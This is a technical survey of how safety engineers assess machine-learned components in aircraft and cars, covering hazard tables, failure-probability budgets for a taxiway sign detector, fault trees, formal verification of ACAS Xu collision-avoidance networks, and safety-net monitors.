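Adding contrast to the description would settle that case but leave others. Cima and colleagues accept that operating limits and image measures may be too shallow to describe the expected inputs, and suggest adding a program that learns to recognize unfamiliar images. They also want developers to estimate how often this program would miss an unfamiliar image. Part of the domain description would then be a learned model, whose intended behavior again comes largely from examples.

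The reply helps least with tracing causes. In the tables that Molloy and McDermid give for a camera that keeps a car in its lane, every row lists "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause. This is true but not very useful, because it restates the deviation. An engineer could go on to ask which filter or connector in the receiver was at fault, but has to look for the causes of the network's errors in the training data or in the conditions where the errors cluster. Guidewords can produce a fairly complete list of the kinds of wrong output and suggest conditions to test, but they cannot identify the particular images that will cause an error.

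### Hazard tables for autonomous aircraft

Many of these difficulties come from machine learning, but others come from removing the pilot and would arise even with hand-written software. Mbaye and colleagues, mostly at NASA's Ames Research Center, consider the standard functional hazard assessment adequate for conventional aircraft and describe where it works less well as aircraft become more autonomous.

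Automation shifts the job of handling the unexpected from the pilot to the aircraft. When a pilot flies into bad weather and copes poorly, the industry treats this as human error and addresses it through training and licensing. If the aircraft has to recognize and avoid the weather itself, the same event is a design problem and belongs in the hazard table. Mbaye and colleagues conclude that the table must now produce requirements for resilience, meaning the ability to keep performing essential functions in adverse conditions. Pilots have traditionally supplied much of that ability, and nobody listed it as an aircraft function.

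The table also has to cover hazards that arise when nothing has failed. These can come from disturbances, from interactions between people, hardware and software, or from contact with other systems. They are numerous, and many depend on operational details that engineers do not yet know early in the design, when they are supposed to fill in the table. For the light aircraft, one such detail might be a gliding club opening next to its home airfield.

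The severity of a hazard also becomes less stable. Conventional assessments already account for the phase of flight and the surroundings, but by qualitative judgment. Mbaye and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed aircraft on a disaster relief mission, whose loss could kill people on the ground in a city but might harm nobody in empty country. If a system is approved only for empty country, its loss might therefore be graded as mild, and that grade becomes wrong once the system drifts outside its approved area. A system's functions can also change with the mission, since a firefighting drone may watch a fire on one flight and deliver supplies on the next.

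They propose supporting the experts with software that searches incident reports for relevant hazards, a formal modeling language in which engineers describe the aircraft's functions, and simulations that run many combinations of faults, weather and operating conditions. The team could repeat the analysis whenever the design or the operation changed. This should help with the combinations, which are already too many for a group of experts to work through by hand, but it helps less with hazards that nobody has imagined. Mbaye and colleagues note that some incident databases are incomplete because they depend on voluntary reports. They also note that simulations take considerable effort to build and check, and still reflect the assumptions of the analyst who sets them up.

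## The case for giving the learned component a failure probability

Once the team has listed and graded the hazards, it can draw the fault tree. Every basic event in a quantitative tree needs a probability. Some engineers would assign a failure probability to a trained network, as they do to the radio receiver but not to hand-written software.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center argues in detail for giving the learned component a failure probability. He derives a limit on a network's error rate from the severity of the harm its errors could cause. Until now, engineers have passed safety objectives down only to hardware. Pai expects they will also have to pass these objectives down to learned components, in addition to assigning development assurance levels, but he finds no guidance on how to do so.

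### Wrong outputs from a deterministic network

Pai accepts that the errors of a network with fixed weights are systematic, because the same input always gives the same output. He argues that the inputs still occur with some probability, so the wrong outputs have a long-run frequency.

Suppose the light aircraft's network always finds an intruder against the sky and always misses one against dark forest. Nothing about the network is random. But if 1 intruder in 100 appears against forest, the network will miss 1 in 100 over a long period of flying. At an airfield surrounded by trees the figure might be 1 in 20 for the same network, so the probability describes the network and its conditions of use together. In general:

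P(wrong output) = Σ w(x) × P(x), summed over all inputs x

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and w(x) is 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Machine learning researchers already estimate a very similar quantity, the generalization error, which is the expected loss on inputs drawn from the conditions of use. The loss is a penalty for each output. For a yes/no classifier, it is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Multiplying each input's penalty by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected loss, which is the sum above. Pai proves that the two quantities are identical. Developers who measure a network's error rate on test data are therefore already estimating the number a safety engineer wants for the fault tree.

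The identity holds for any set of inputs, but engineers need to choose the set carefully. If only 1 image in 100 contains a sign, a network that never reports a sign has an error rate of 1%, yet it misses every sign. Pai avoids this problem by considering only scenes that contain a sign, which makes the error rate equal to the miss rate.

The same sum could be applied to hand-written programs, which are also deterministic, but programmers can usually fix an error once they find it. A developer who finds a picture of a glider that the network missed can add it to the training data, but retraining may change the network's response to other pictures, and some errors will remain. It seems reasonable to describe errors by a rate when there are enough of them to count and no way to remove them one at a time. The rate is useful only if the mix of inputs stays stable and testers can sample from it.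 Critics of this view doubt that these conditions hold.

### From a minor hazard to a limit per sign

Pai's example is a system that helps aircraft on the ground detect No Entry signs. These signs mark parts of an airport that aircraft must not enter, such as the wrong end of a one-way taxiway. A forward-facing camera captures images, software prepares them, and a neural network checks each one for a sign. Other software then determines whether the sign is really there. If it is, the emergency braking controller signals the flight warning system to alert the crew. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves braking out of the analysis.

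The pilot is supposed to see the sign and slow down even without the alert, which is there to help a distracted crew. Failure of the alert therefore reduces the safety margin only slightly, so the hazard assessment rates both a lost alert and a malfunctioning one as minor, with a safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

The system and most of its numbers come from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, a case study at the Technical University of Munich by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024). Their fault tree allows the network's misses to cause a failure on at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ of flights. This is a tenth of the objective for the whole alert, which is 4 × 10⁻³ over an assumed average flight of four hours, and the rest is left for other causes. They also assume that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight, so the allowance per sign is 2 ×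 10⁻⁴.

Pai states this limit per taxi operation, which is consistent with the halving if the aircraft passes one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back.

In his own version of the tree, the top event is "malfunction of the alert". Below it are a malfunction of the flight warning system and a malfunction of the braking controller, which includes a wrong input from the learned component. He groups the random hardware failures into one event and leaves out errors in the conventional software, as ARP4761A recommends. He keeps the learned component as a basic event representing insufficient performance, which he acknowledges departs from conventional practice.

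The system has a single channel, so the failure of any element makes the alert fail. In fault tree terms, failure of the learned component is a minimal cut set on its own. Pai considers the single-channel design a cautious starting point, because a design with a second channel could tolerate a less reliable network.

### Twelve images and a vote

To work out how good the network has to be from the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, developers also need to know how many images of each sign it processes. That number depends on how fast the aircraft taxis and how soon it has to stop. At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, or 15.43 meters per second, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react travels 46 meters before braking. Braking at 6 meters per second squared takes another 20 meters. If the system must be able to detect the sign from 85 meters away, this leaves about 19 meters, or 1.2 seconds, for detection.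 The system collects 12 images in that window, or roughly ten per second.

The software after the network counts the detections. If at least 6 of the 12 images contain one, in any order, it confirms the sign. The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. If each image has the same probability p of a miss, and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

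P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images are misses. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other five terms bring the total to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the fault tree's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The failure probability reaches that limit when p is about 0.124. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image and keeps the difference as a margin.

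The margin is narrower than it looks. A network that missed the sign in 20% of images would fail to confirm 3.9 signs in 1,000, almost 20 times the limit. But a network that misses the sign in 10% of images is not very good by current standards, and with the vote it would fail to confirm only one sign in 20,000. Successive images of one sign resemble each other, as he admits, so the misses are not really independent.

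The number of detections required can be changed. If 5 were enough, the permitted miss rate would rise to around 0.177 per image, and if the system needed 7, it would fall to around 0.087. A lower threshold makes the requirement easier for the developers to meet, but it also makes false alerts more likely. If the network reported a sign in one image in ten when none was there, then by the same formula the system would confirm a nonexistent sign in about 5 of every 10,000 batches of 12 images. The aircraft produces a new batch every 1.2 seconds, or 500 in ten minutes of taxiing, so roughly one taxi of that length in four would bring a false alert.

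Pai leaves false detections for later work and says this makes his requirements too optimistic. The omission is tolerable for an alert that a pilot can ignore, but it would matter much more for automatic braking. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians, derives requirements on its network from the two hazards of missing a pedestrian and braking without cause. A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but has no chance to counteract sudden braking on an empty road.

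### How the limit changes with severity

Because the limit comes from the hazard assessment, engineers can recalculate it when the consequences change. The Munich group had already graded a related system, a runway sign classifier, in this way. In the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics slides *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, the classifier needs development assurance level D if it only announces signs to a pilot, level C if it also makes emergency stops that the pilot can override, and level A or B if it supports an aircraft with no pilot. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes the move from level D to level C, which required both architectural changes and assurance techniques specific to machine learning.

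The table below applies the binomial formula to each severity class, using the objectives for large airplanes. The rest of the example is unchanged, including the learned component's share of the total and the 6-in-12 vote.

| Severity of the missing alert | Limit per sign | Highest permitted miss rate per image |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 |
| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.06 |
| Hazardous | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.03 |
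| Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.016 |

Each step makes the limit per sign 100 times stricter but only about halves the permitted miss rate per image. A failure takes seven misses, so halving the chance of each one divides the chance of failure by about 2⁷, or 128. By this calculation, a network that misses 1 image in 63 could guard against a catastrophe. Few engineers would accept that, and the FAA's rule against single failures would exclude the design anyway. The last rows are less trustworthy because they depend far more on the assumption that misses are independent than the row for a minor failure does.

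### How many test images are enough

Nobody can measure the true miss rate exactly, because that would require every image the system will ever receive. Developers measure the rate on a test set and need to know how far it could be from the truth. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. If n is the number of independent test images and ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true rates, then

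P(difference greater than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to a chosen value δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The required miss rate is 0.1 and the highest tolerable one is 0.124, a difference of 0.024. He takes half of this as a safety margin, so ε = 0.012, and chooses δ = 0.001. The formula then gives a sample size of 26,393 images. If the network misses no more than 10% of them, the developers can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is below 11.2%, provided that the images are independent and representative of the conditions of use.

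Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images needed, to more than 105,000. These estimates are pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors. Pai mentions that the normal approximation to the binomial could reduce them. For a miss rate near 0.1, that approximation gives about 6,800 images at the original tolerance, a quarter of the Hoeffding estimate.

The independence condition is the hardest to meet, because 12 images from one approach to one sign are not 12 independent samples. If testers kept only one image per approach, 26,393 images would require 26,393 approaches, ideally spread over many airports and kinds of weather. That is still much less taxiing than it would take to observe failures directly at a rate of 2 in 10,000 with the same relative precision.

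Most of the paper's ten requirements restate these limits at different levels. For example, the network's false negative rate in testing must be at most 0.1, which is equivalent to a recall (the share of real signs that it finds) of at least 0.9. One requirement that is harder to interpret limits the proportion of misses per batch of 12 images to 0.187, which Pai obtains by adding one standard deviation to the mean. Read literally, this allows at most two misses in 12. A network that exactly met the limit of 0.1 would break this rule in about one batch in nine, even though the vote would still easily confirm the sign.

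He would eventually include failures caused by blurred, damaged or otherwise abnormal images in the same error rate. Machine learning researchers usually measure robustness to such images separately. From a safety standpoint, he sees these failures as a sign that the operational design domain was badly described, because a complete description would include such images and their probability.

### What the 2025 paper corrects

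Pai keeps the budgets and the 12-image window from Dmitriev and colleagues, but he thinks they applied fault tree analysis incorrectly. He says their hazard assessment recognized only one kind of malfunction, an alert the crew did not need, and treated a missing alert as equivalent to losing the alerting function. He objects that an alert can be missing while the braking controller and the warning system are both available and working.

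The difference affects how engineers would address the problem, because a self-test can detect that a processor has failed but not that a working network has missed a sign. The correction does not change the objective in this example because both conditions are minor. By Pai's reasoning, an ordinary miss by Daedalean's traffic detector would also count as an undetected wrong output rather than an unannounced loss of function, though the severity would be the same when a threat is present.

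He also extends the learned component to include the vote, which the earlier study put inside the braking controller and called tracking. He calls it detection confirmation and groups it with the network because the two work so closely together. The learned component then produces one decision per sign, which is the event that the fault tree needs.

The last correction is to the arithmetic. Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution to calculate a permitted miss rate of 0.19 with 5 detections needed for confirmation, though they acknowledged that the binomial distribution is more precise. The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare events with no upper limit, so it gives some probability to 13 misses in 12 images. Under the binomial formula, a system with those settings would fail to confirm about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit per sign.

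### When the output is a quantity

The proof that failure probability equals generalization error covers only yes/no answers. Many networks instead estimate a quantity, such as a distance, and the estimate is almost never exactly right. To count failures, engineers first have to decide how large an error is acceptable.

In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with the helicopter division of the manufacturer Leonardo, Dalla Corte (2026) gives a learned component in a helicopter system a failure probability. The example network predicts how the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds, to help a pilot line up with a runway. Dalla Corte counts an output as a failure if its error exceeds 0.2 nautical miles, a tolerance he derives from the accuracy that navigation rules require on approach. He treats the share of test outputs over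 this tolerance, the "exceedance rate", as an empirical failure probability.

He also sets a separate limit for the conditions in which the network does worst, because an average can hide poor performance there. In his illustrative table, the exceedance rate is 0.3% by day in good visibility and 4.8% at night in poor visibility. If the worst failure is major, he allows an overall rate of 5%, minus a margin for performance on new data, and a rate of 7.5% in the worst conditions.

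Dalla Corte describes these limits as ambitious for the current state of the art but still reachable. They become stricter with severity, but they are based on what networks can achieve rather than derived from a fault tree, so they do not show what the helicopter can tolerate.

Dalla Corte sketches a conversion to flight hours, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a system failure. Suppose the network produces five outputs per second, or 18,000 per hour, and 5% of them exceed the tolerance. If a single bad output is enough, the system will almost certainly fail every hour. If a failure takes ten bad outputs in a row and the errors are independent, it will happen less than once in 100 million hours. Dalla Corte leaves the conversion to future work because of its strong assumptions, and he doubts that objectives written for hardware will suit learned components. For the sign detector,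 Pai's voting rule defines exactly which combinations of wrong outputs count as a failure.

### A fault tree for road vehicles

A learned component can be included in a fault tree without having a meaningful failure probability. Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, built a tree with "collision" as the top event and 29 basic events below it. These include camera failure, failure to detect an existing object, misclassification, delayed response to an obstacle, bad weather and cyberattack.

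They express the rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. Their limit for collisions is 100 FIT, or one collision in 10 million hours. At that rate, the probability of a collision over 10,000 hours of driving is 1 − e^(−λt), or about 0.001.

The 100 FIT budget comes from ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, which grades functions by Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. It is the level B target for random hardware failures, but Dai and Kantarci apply it "notionally" to the entire vehicle, including the software. They report that perception accounts for 46.06 FIT, nearly half of the budget, and conclude that perception contributes most to the risk of collision.

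They assigned the rates of the individual events at random, subject to the total of 100 FIT, rather than measuring them or estimating them from accident data. They then converted the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities that can be updated with evidence, and repeated the calculation over ten times to obtain averages and confidence intervals. Both models gave a collision probability of 0.001, which shows that the conversion was correct but not how likely real cars are to collide.

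The main result also follows largely from the structure of the fault tree. Eighteen of the basic events can each cause a collision alone, and together they account for the full 100 FIT. The last column of the table below shows what each group would receive if the 100 FIT were split equally among the 18.

| Group | Events that can cause a collision alone | Reported rate (FIT) | Rate with equal shares (FIT) |
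|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 8 | 46.06 | 44.4 |
| Decision-making | 3 | 18.85 | 16.7 |
| Motion control | 3 | 16.16 | 16.7 |
| External conditions | 4 | 18.93 | 22.2 |

Perception ranks highest because the tree divides it into more events than anything else. If Dai and Kantarci had drawn perception as two events and braking as eight, braking would probably have ranked highest under the same procedure. The tree's structure has the opposite effect on the sensors. Their five failures sit under an AND gate, so a collision requires the camera, lidar, radar, GPS and motion sensor all to fail. At about 6 FIT each, the chance of that in 10,000 hours is around 1 in 10²¹, so the sensors contribute almost nothing to the result.

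The paper presents its numbers as targets, which do not have to be measurements. Pai's budget also rests on a choice, to give the network's misses a tenth of the total, but he carries the calculation through to something a developer can count. A target of 6.46 FIT for "failure to detect existing objects" allows one such failure in about 155 million hours. The vehicle must overlook objects far more often than that without hitting them, so the figure can only refer to misses that end in a collision. It therefore already includes the effects of the tracker, the brakes and the other driver's reactions, which a fault tree is supposed to separate.

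Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, repeats this tree and is more open about the difficulty. The thesis acknowledges that learned components are hard to represent in traditional fault trees, and that ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for functional insufficiencies, has no numerical targets like those in ISO 26262. The lack of an official figure for a missed object may explain why the tree uses one meant for hardware.

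### A requirement that developers can test

"The network shall miss a No Entry sign in at most 10% of images" is an ordinary engineering requirement. A team can train a network and test it against this requirement without knowing anything about flight hours or severity classes. A manufacturer can also put the requirement in a supplier's contract before the rest of the aircraft exists. Dalla Corte sees a similar practical advantage in his exceedance rate, because the buyer can find out whether the model is good enough without installing it.

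The engineers can justify choosing 10% rather than 5% or 20% by pointing to each step that led to it. Pai found that earlier work on pedestrian detection gave target values for networks without clearly showing how those values followed from a safety objective. He has shared parts of his method with the EUROCAE and SAE committees that are writing an aviation standard for machine learning. Slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, list that standard for publication at the end of 2026.

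He claims only that the method specifies requirements. Showing that a finished system meets them is a separate task, for which he rules out the binomial shortcut. Testers have to run the whole learned component on real image sequences, keeping the similarities between images, and check both the per-sign and per-image limits.

The calculation also helps when a network falls short. Suppose the best network a team can train misses 15% of images. If the system needs 6 detections to confirm a sign, it would fail to confirm about 7 signs in 10,000, more than three times the limit. If 5 detections were enough, it would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 and meet the limit, but it would also give more false alerts. The team could also ask for a lower taxi speed. At 20 knots instead of 30, the aircraft needs about 40 meters to react and stop, so the system would have 4.4 seconds to find the sign instead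 of 1.2. How much the extra images from that time would help depends on how much they differ.

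## The case for proving or guarding the learned component

Pai's calculation produces an error rate, which holds only for the mix of conditions that testers sampled. Other engineers prefer not to base a safety claim on such a rate. Some try to prove that a network can never give certain dangerous outputs. Others add a conventional component to block or replace the network's mistakes, and base the claim on that component.

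*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why engineers cannot verify a network against a complete specification, as they would a conventional part. The network's specification is mostly a set of examples, a difficulty already met in guideword analysis, and even if a complete specification existed, training would not guarantee that the network met it. The paper proposes instead to prove the safety of the whole system, including the aircraft's motion, without first specifying the network.

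Much of this work uses ACAS X, where the lack of a specification matters less. Its table gives a correct answer for every encounter on a fine grid, so engineers can compare a network with the table point by point.

### A table and the networks that copy it

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, chooses among five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The choice depends on the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Its tables cover 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 headings, 12 values for each speed and 10 times, which makes nearly 90 million combinations for each of the five possible previous advisories. They take up more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory.

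Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two simplified open-source versions, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. A computer gives each advisory a in each state s a score Q(s, a), and repeats the following update until the scores settle:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

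R is the reward for the current second, the penalty described earlier with its sign reversed. T is the probability that the encounter moves to state s′ in the next second, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The maximum is the score of the best advisory a′ in that next state, and γ is a discount factor that makes the scores converge. The system issues the advisory with the highest score.

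Developers then train networks to reproduce the scores. A small error matters only if it changes which advisory scores best, so the training penalizes such errors much more heavily. For VerticalCAS, it penalizes understating the best advisory's score at least 320 times as heavily as overstating it by the same amount. Nine networks replaced 1.22 gigabytes of VerticalCAS scores with 103 kilobytes and chose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. For HorizontalCAS, 40 networks replaced 40.6 megabytes with 442 kilobytes and matched the table's advisory 97.9% of the time.

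For ACAS Xu, *Reluplex* (2017) describes networks that need less than 3 megabytes and reports that, in initial results, the compression did not compromise safety. The networks sometimes did better than the table because their output varies smoothly between grid points.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared the lookup tables with five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks that researchers most often use. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table's answer was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where the table called for a turn.

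An overall average can hide this. If nine states in ten needed no maneuver, a network that was right in 98% of those and 57% of the rest would still agree with the table 94% of the time. Not every disagreement is dangerous. A weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as an error, but the system can correct it a second later. The rate of agreement therefore does not show whether the networks are safe. Simulation does not show this either, because a finite number of simulated encounters leaves untested states between them. Earlier certification work used 1.5 million encounters, which *Reluplex* describes as insufficient for a network with continuous inputs.

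### What a verification tool decides

Reluplex is a program that checks whether any input to a neural network within a given range produces an output with a given property. It returns such an input if one exists and otherwise proves that none does.

The networks it handles use only one nonlinear operation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A network with a single ReLU is small enough to check by hand. Let x be the number of seconds until two aircraft lose separation, and let the hidden unit compute h = max(0, 10 − x). The score for "climb" is 2h, and the score for "clear of conflict" is always 4. An engineer wants to know whether "clear of conflict" can ever win or tie when x is 9 or less.

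Between x = 0 and x = 9 the unit is active, so h = 10 − x. "Clear of conflict" wins or ties if 4 ≥ 2(10 − x), which means x ≥ 8. The tool would return a counterexample such as x = 8.5. If the engineer asked about 0 to 7 seconds instead, the tool would prove that no counterexample exists. The proof would cover every value in that range, including those a tester would be unlikely to try, such as 6.3071.

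Each hidden unit is either active or inactive, and once every unit's state is fixed, the rest is linear algebra. A network with 270 hidden units has about 10⁸¹ combinations of states. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, and considers a unit's two states separately only when necessary. Its worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network, so most of this work uses networks of a few hundred units rather than image detectors with millions of parameters.

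The early ACAS Xu proofs covered properties such as "advise a strong right turn when the intruder approaches from the left". Julian and Kochenderfer call these sanity checks. A network could satisfy all of them and still steer an aircraft into a collision through a series of individually reasonable advisories.

### The search for unsafe advisories

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) used Reluplex to check a harder property of an early set of VerticalCAS networks. It calls an advisory "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it for one second and then still avoid the intruder with the strongest reversal or strengthening the system can issue. If a system always gives a safeable advisory when one exists, an intruder that starts in the safeable region can never come too close.

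The boundary of this region is curved because an accelerating aircraft follows a parabola, but Reluplex accepts only straight lines. The team replaced the curves with line segments placed to enlarge the unsafe region. They also divided the aircraft's climb rates into 100 narrow ranges and used the worst rate in each. This produced 42,032 queries, each checking whether the network gave an unsafe advisory anywhere in a small region where a safe one was available.

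Reluplex took 11 hours and found 3,957 counterexamples, so 9.4% of the queries found at least one unsafe advisory. In about two thirds of the counterexamples, the network output "clear of conflict" when the aircraft needed to maneuver. Each query stops at the first bad input, so the 9.4% does not measure how much of each region is bad or how often aircraft fly through it, and it is not an error rate in Pai's sense.

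Some of the counterexamples revealed real problems, such as a large area where a collision was imminent and the network still advised no maneuver. But many others lay on the border between "climb" and "descend". For a level intruder near the aircraft's own altitude, there can be a single point where the safe advisory switches from one to the other, and no trained network will switch at exactly that point. Julian and colleagues concede that the requirement was too strict and suggest checking only states where at least two advisories are safe. That would remove many harmless counterexamples, but it would also skip a strip of states where the choice of advisory matters a great deal.

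### Following an encounter to its end

Julian and Kochenderfer then asked whether a series of advisories can end in a near mid-air collision, rather than whether each advisory is safe. Their method divides all possible encounters into small boxes. For each box, the verification tool ReluVal lists every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it. The method then uses the equations of motion to find all the boxes the encounter could reach one second later under any of those advisories.

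Suppose that a level-flying intruder is 300 to 310 feet above an aircraft climbing at 10 to 12 feet per second, and the network's only possible advisory in that box is to descend. If the pilot accelerates downwards at between 10.2 and 14.2 feet per second squared, the relative altitude after one second is

lowest: 300 − 12 + 10.2/2 = 293.1 feet

highest: 310 − 10 + 14.2/2 = 307.1 feet

Every box that overlaps this range counts as reachable, even if only a corner of it is. The calculation starts with all the boxes where an encounter can begin and repeats this step until a near mid-air collision becomes reachable or the set of reachable boxes stops changing. If the set stops changing and includes no near mid-air collision, the network is safe for all time under the assumed motion. VerticalCAS required 52.5 million queries and about 5.5 hours of processor time, and HorizontalCAS required 14.8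 billion queries and 227 hours.

| System | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Intruder stays level; pilot responds at once, within 5 ft/s² of the nominal acceleration | Safe, with at least 101 feet of separation |
| Vertical | Same, but within 6 ft/s² | Not proven |
| Vertical | Nominal acceleration, but the pilot may act on advisories up to 3 seconds old | Not proven, but safe if the system blocks repeated reversals |
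| Horizontal | Intruder is slower and flies straight; own aircraft turns at exactly the nominal rate | Safe, with at least 1,046 feet of separation |
| Horizontal | Turn rates of both aircraft vary by 0.2 degrees per second | Safe only after retraining, with more frequent alerts |
| Horizontal | Both aircraft fly at the same speed | Not proven |
| Horizontal | Position errors of up to 5% of the range | Not proven |

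The method always overestimates what can happen, so a case it cannot prove safe may still be safe. In the pilot-delay case, however, the analysis found a plausible danger. The network advises a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The pilot passes through the intruder's altitude, and the network then reverses its advice. Blocking the second reversal fixed this without changing the network.

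The proofs assume a narrower range of motion than the VerticalCAS table does. The calculation of the table allowed the intruder to accelerate up or down at an eighth of gravity and assigned a probability to each case. A proof has to rule out near mid-air collisions however improbable they are, so it cannot allow every maneuver that the table treats as unlikely. The horizontal proof also requires the intruder to be slower than the aircraft, because a faster one could chase it down. This condition is awkward for a light aircraft, since most of the traffic that could hit it from behind is faster.

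The calculation also moves in one-second steps, and Clavière and colleagues criticize an earlier ACAS Xu proof for checking only separate instants. Their own method covers all the time in between, for controllers with conventional processing before and after the network. The gap between steps hardly matters for HorizontalCAS, because the two aircraft close at no more than 385 feet per second. Within half a second of any step, a separation of 1,046 feet can shrink only to about 850 feet, still well above the 500-foot limit. The gap might matter for the vertical result, where the separation is 101 feet and the margin is one foot.

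The demonstration by Clavière and colleagues makes similar assumptions: both aircraft are at the same altitude, the intruder flies straight at 600 feet per second, and the equipped aircraft flies at 700. Within their limits, these proofs are much stronger than a test result, but an operator still has to show that real intruders stay within those limits. A pilot or an intruder leaving the assumed range then becomes a basic event in the fault tree, and its probability may be harder to estimate than the network's error rate.

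### Safety nets

Because ACAS X has a table of right answers, engineers can also keep the parts of the table that the network gets wrong. Mathieu Damour and co-authors introduced this hybrid design, called a safety net, in 2021. A conventional program checks whether the encounter is in a stored list of known problem cases. If it is, the program uses the table's answer, and otherwise it uses the network's.

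*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2021 team built its list. The team divided the encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network's possible advisories in each box matched the table's. The team listed every box that failed the check or that the tools could not decide. The networks agreed with the table in about 95% to 96% of cases, and the lists took up 39 to 162 kilobytes, compared with 122 to 218 megabytes for the networks. The demonstration covered one fixed speed for each aircraft and only encounters in which the two aircraft had already lost vertical separation.

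Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center took a simpler approach in August 2026. They ran versions of the HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS networks on every grid point and stored each point where the network was wrong. They could safely train and test on the same data, normally a serious mistake, because the network only has to memorize a finite table and the developers can check every entry. The measured error rate on this grid is therefore the true error rate, whereas Pai had to bound the difference between the two by sampling.

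| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both fit in a flight computer with 512 megabytes and produce an answer in under 60 microseconds on a workstation, and updates are one second apart. A less accurate network needs a longer list, but the combined output still matches the table. Christensen and colleagues can therefore satisfy several of EASA's proposed requirements for machine learning without a statistical argument.

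The memory savings are smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. It compares its totals with the 4 GiB needed for a full ACAS X table, but its two systems are much smaller than the real one. Compared with the sizes Julian and Kochenderfer give for similar simplified tables, the safety nets reduce memory by a factor of about eight for the horizontal system and between five and six for the vertical one. A plain list of the best advisory at each grid point, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB respectively, in each case less than the safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical total to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list. They also warn that the full ACAS Xu grid would have over a billion points in each partition, too many for a plain list, and that nobody has yet built a safety net at that scale.

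The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. Between them, the program uses the nearest point, whereas the original tables blend the scores of neighboring points. The horizontal grid has 41 directions, about 9 degrees apart, so an intruder can be 4.5 degrees from the nearest one. At a range of 10,000 feet, that puts it nearly 800 feet to the side, more than the 500-foot limit. The 2021 design avoided this gap by checking whole boxes.

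A network may be unnecessary if its only purpose is to save memory. Boniol and colleagues compress the ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes/no questions about the digits of the input. Neighboring encounters usually have the same advisory, so large parts of the flowchart repeat, and the program stores each repeated part once. One table of nearly 90 million states became a diagram with 483,638 nodes and exactly the same advisories. Like the 2026 safety nets, the diagram keeps only the best advisory and discards the scores, which ACAS X needs to avoid several intruders at once. For a single intruder, though, using the diagram removes the learned component from the hazard analysis, so an airworthiness authority would have little apparent reason to prefer a network with corrections.

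A learned component can match the table and still be unsafe. The table's intruder model can be wrong. Julian and colleagues found that the VerticalCAS policy, like the simplified logic that Katz and colleagues describe, tended to advise "clear of conflict" when a collision was already unavoidable, so from 6 seconds before loss of separation onward, they used the policy's advice for the 6-second point. The table also cannot correct its inputs. If a camera channel reports three times the true range, even a perfect copy of the table will give the advisory for an intruder three times as far away.

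### A fault tree with a monitor

A safety net is one kind of monitor, a separate component that checks a learned component's input or output and can block or replace it. Without a monitor, a wrong output from the network is enough to cause the top event. Adding one puts an AND gate in the fault tree, so the top event occurs only if the network's output is wrong and the monitor misses it.

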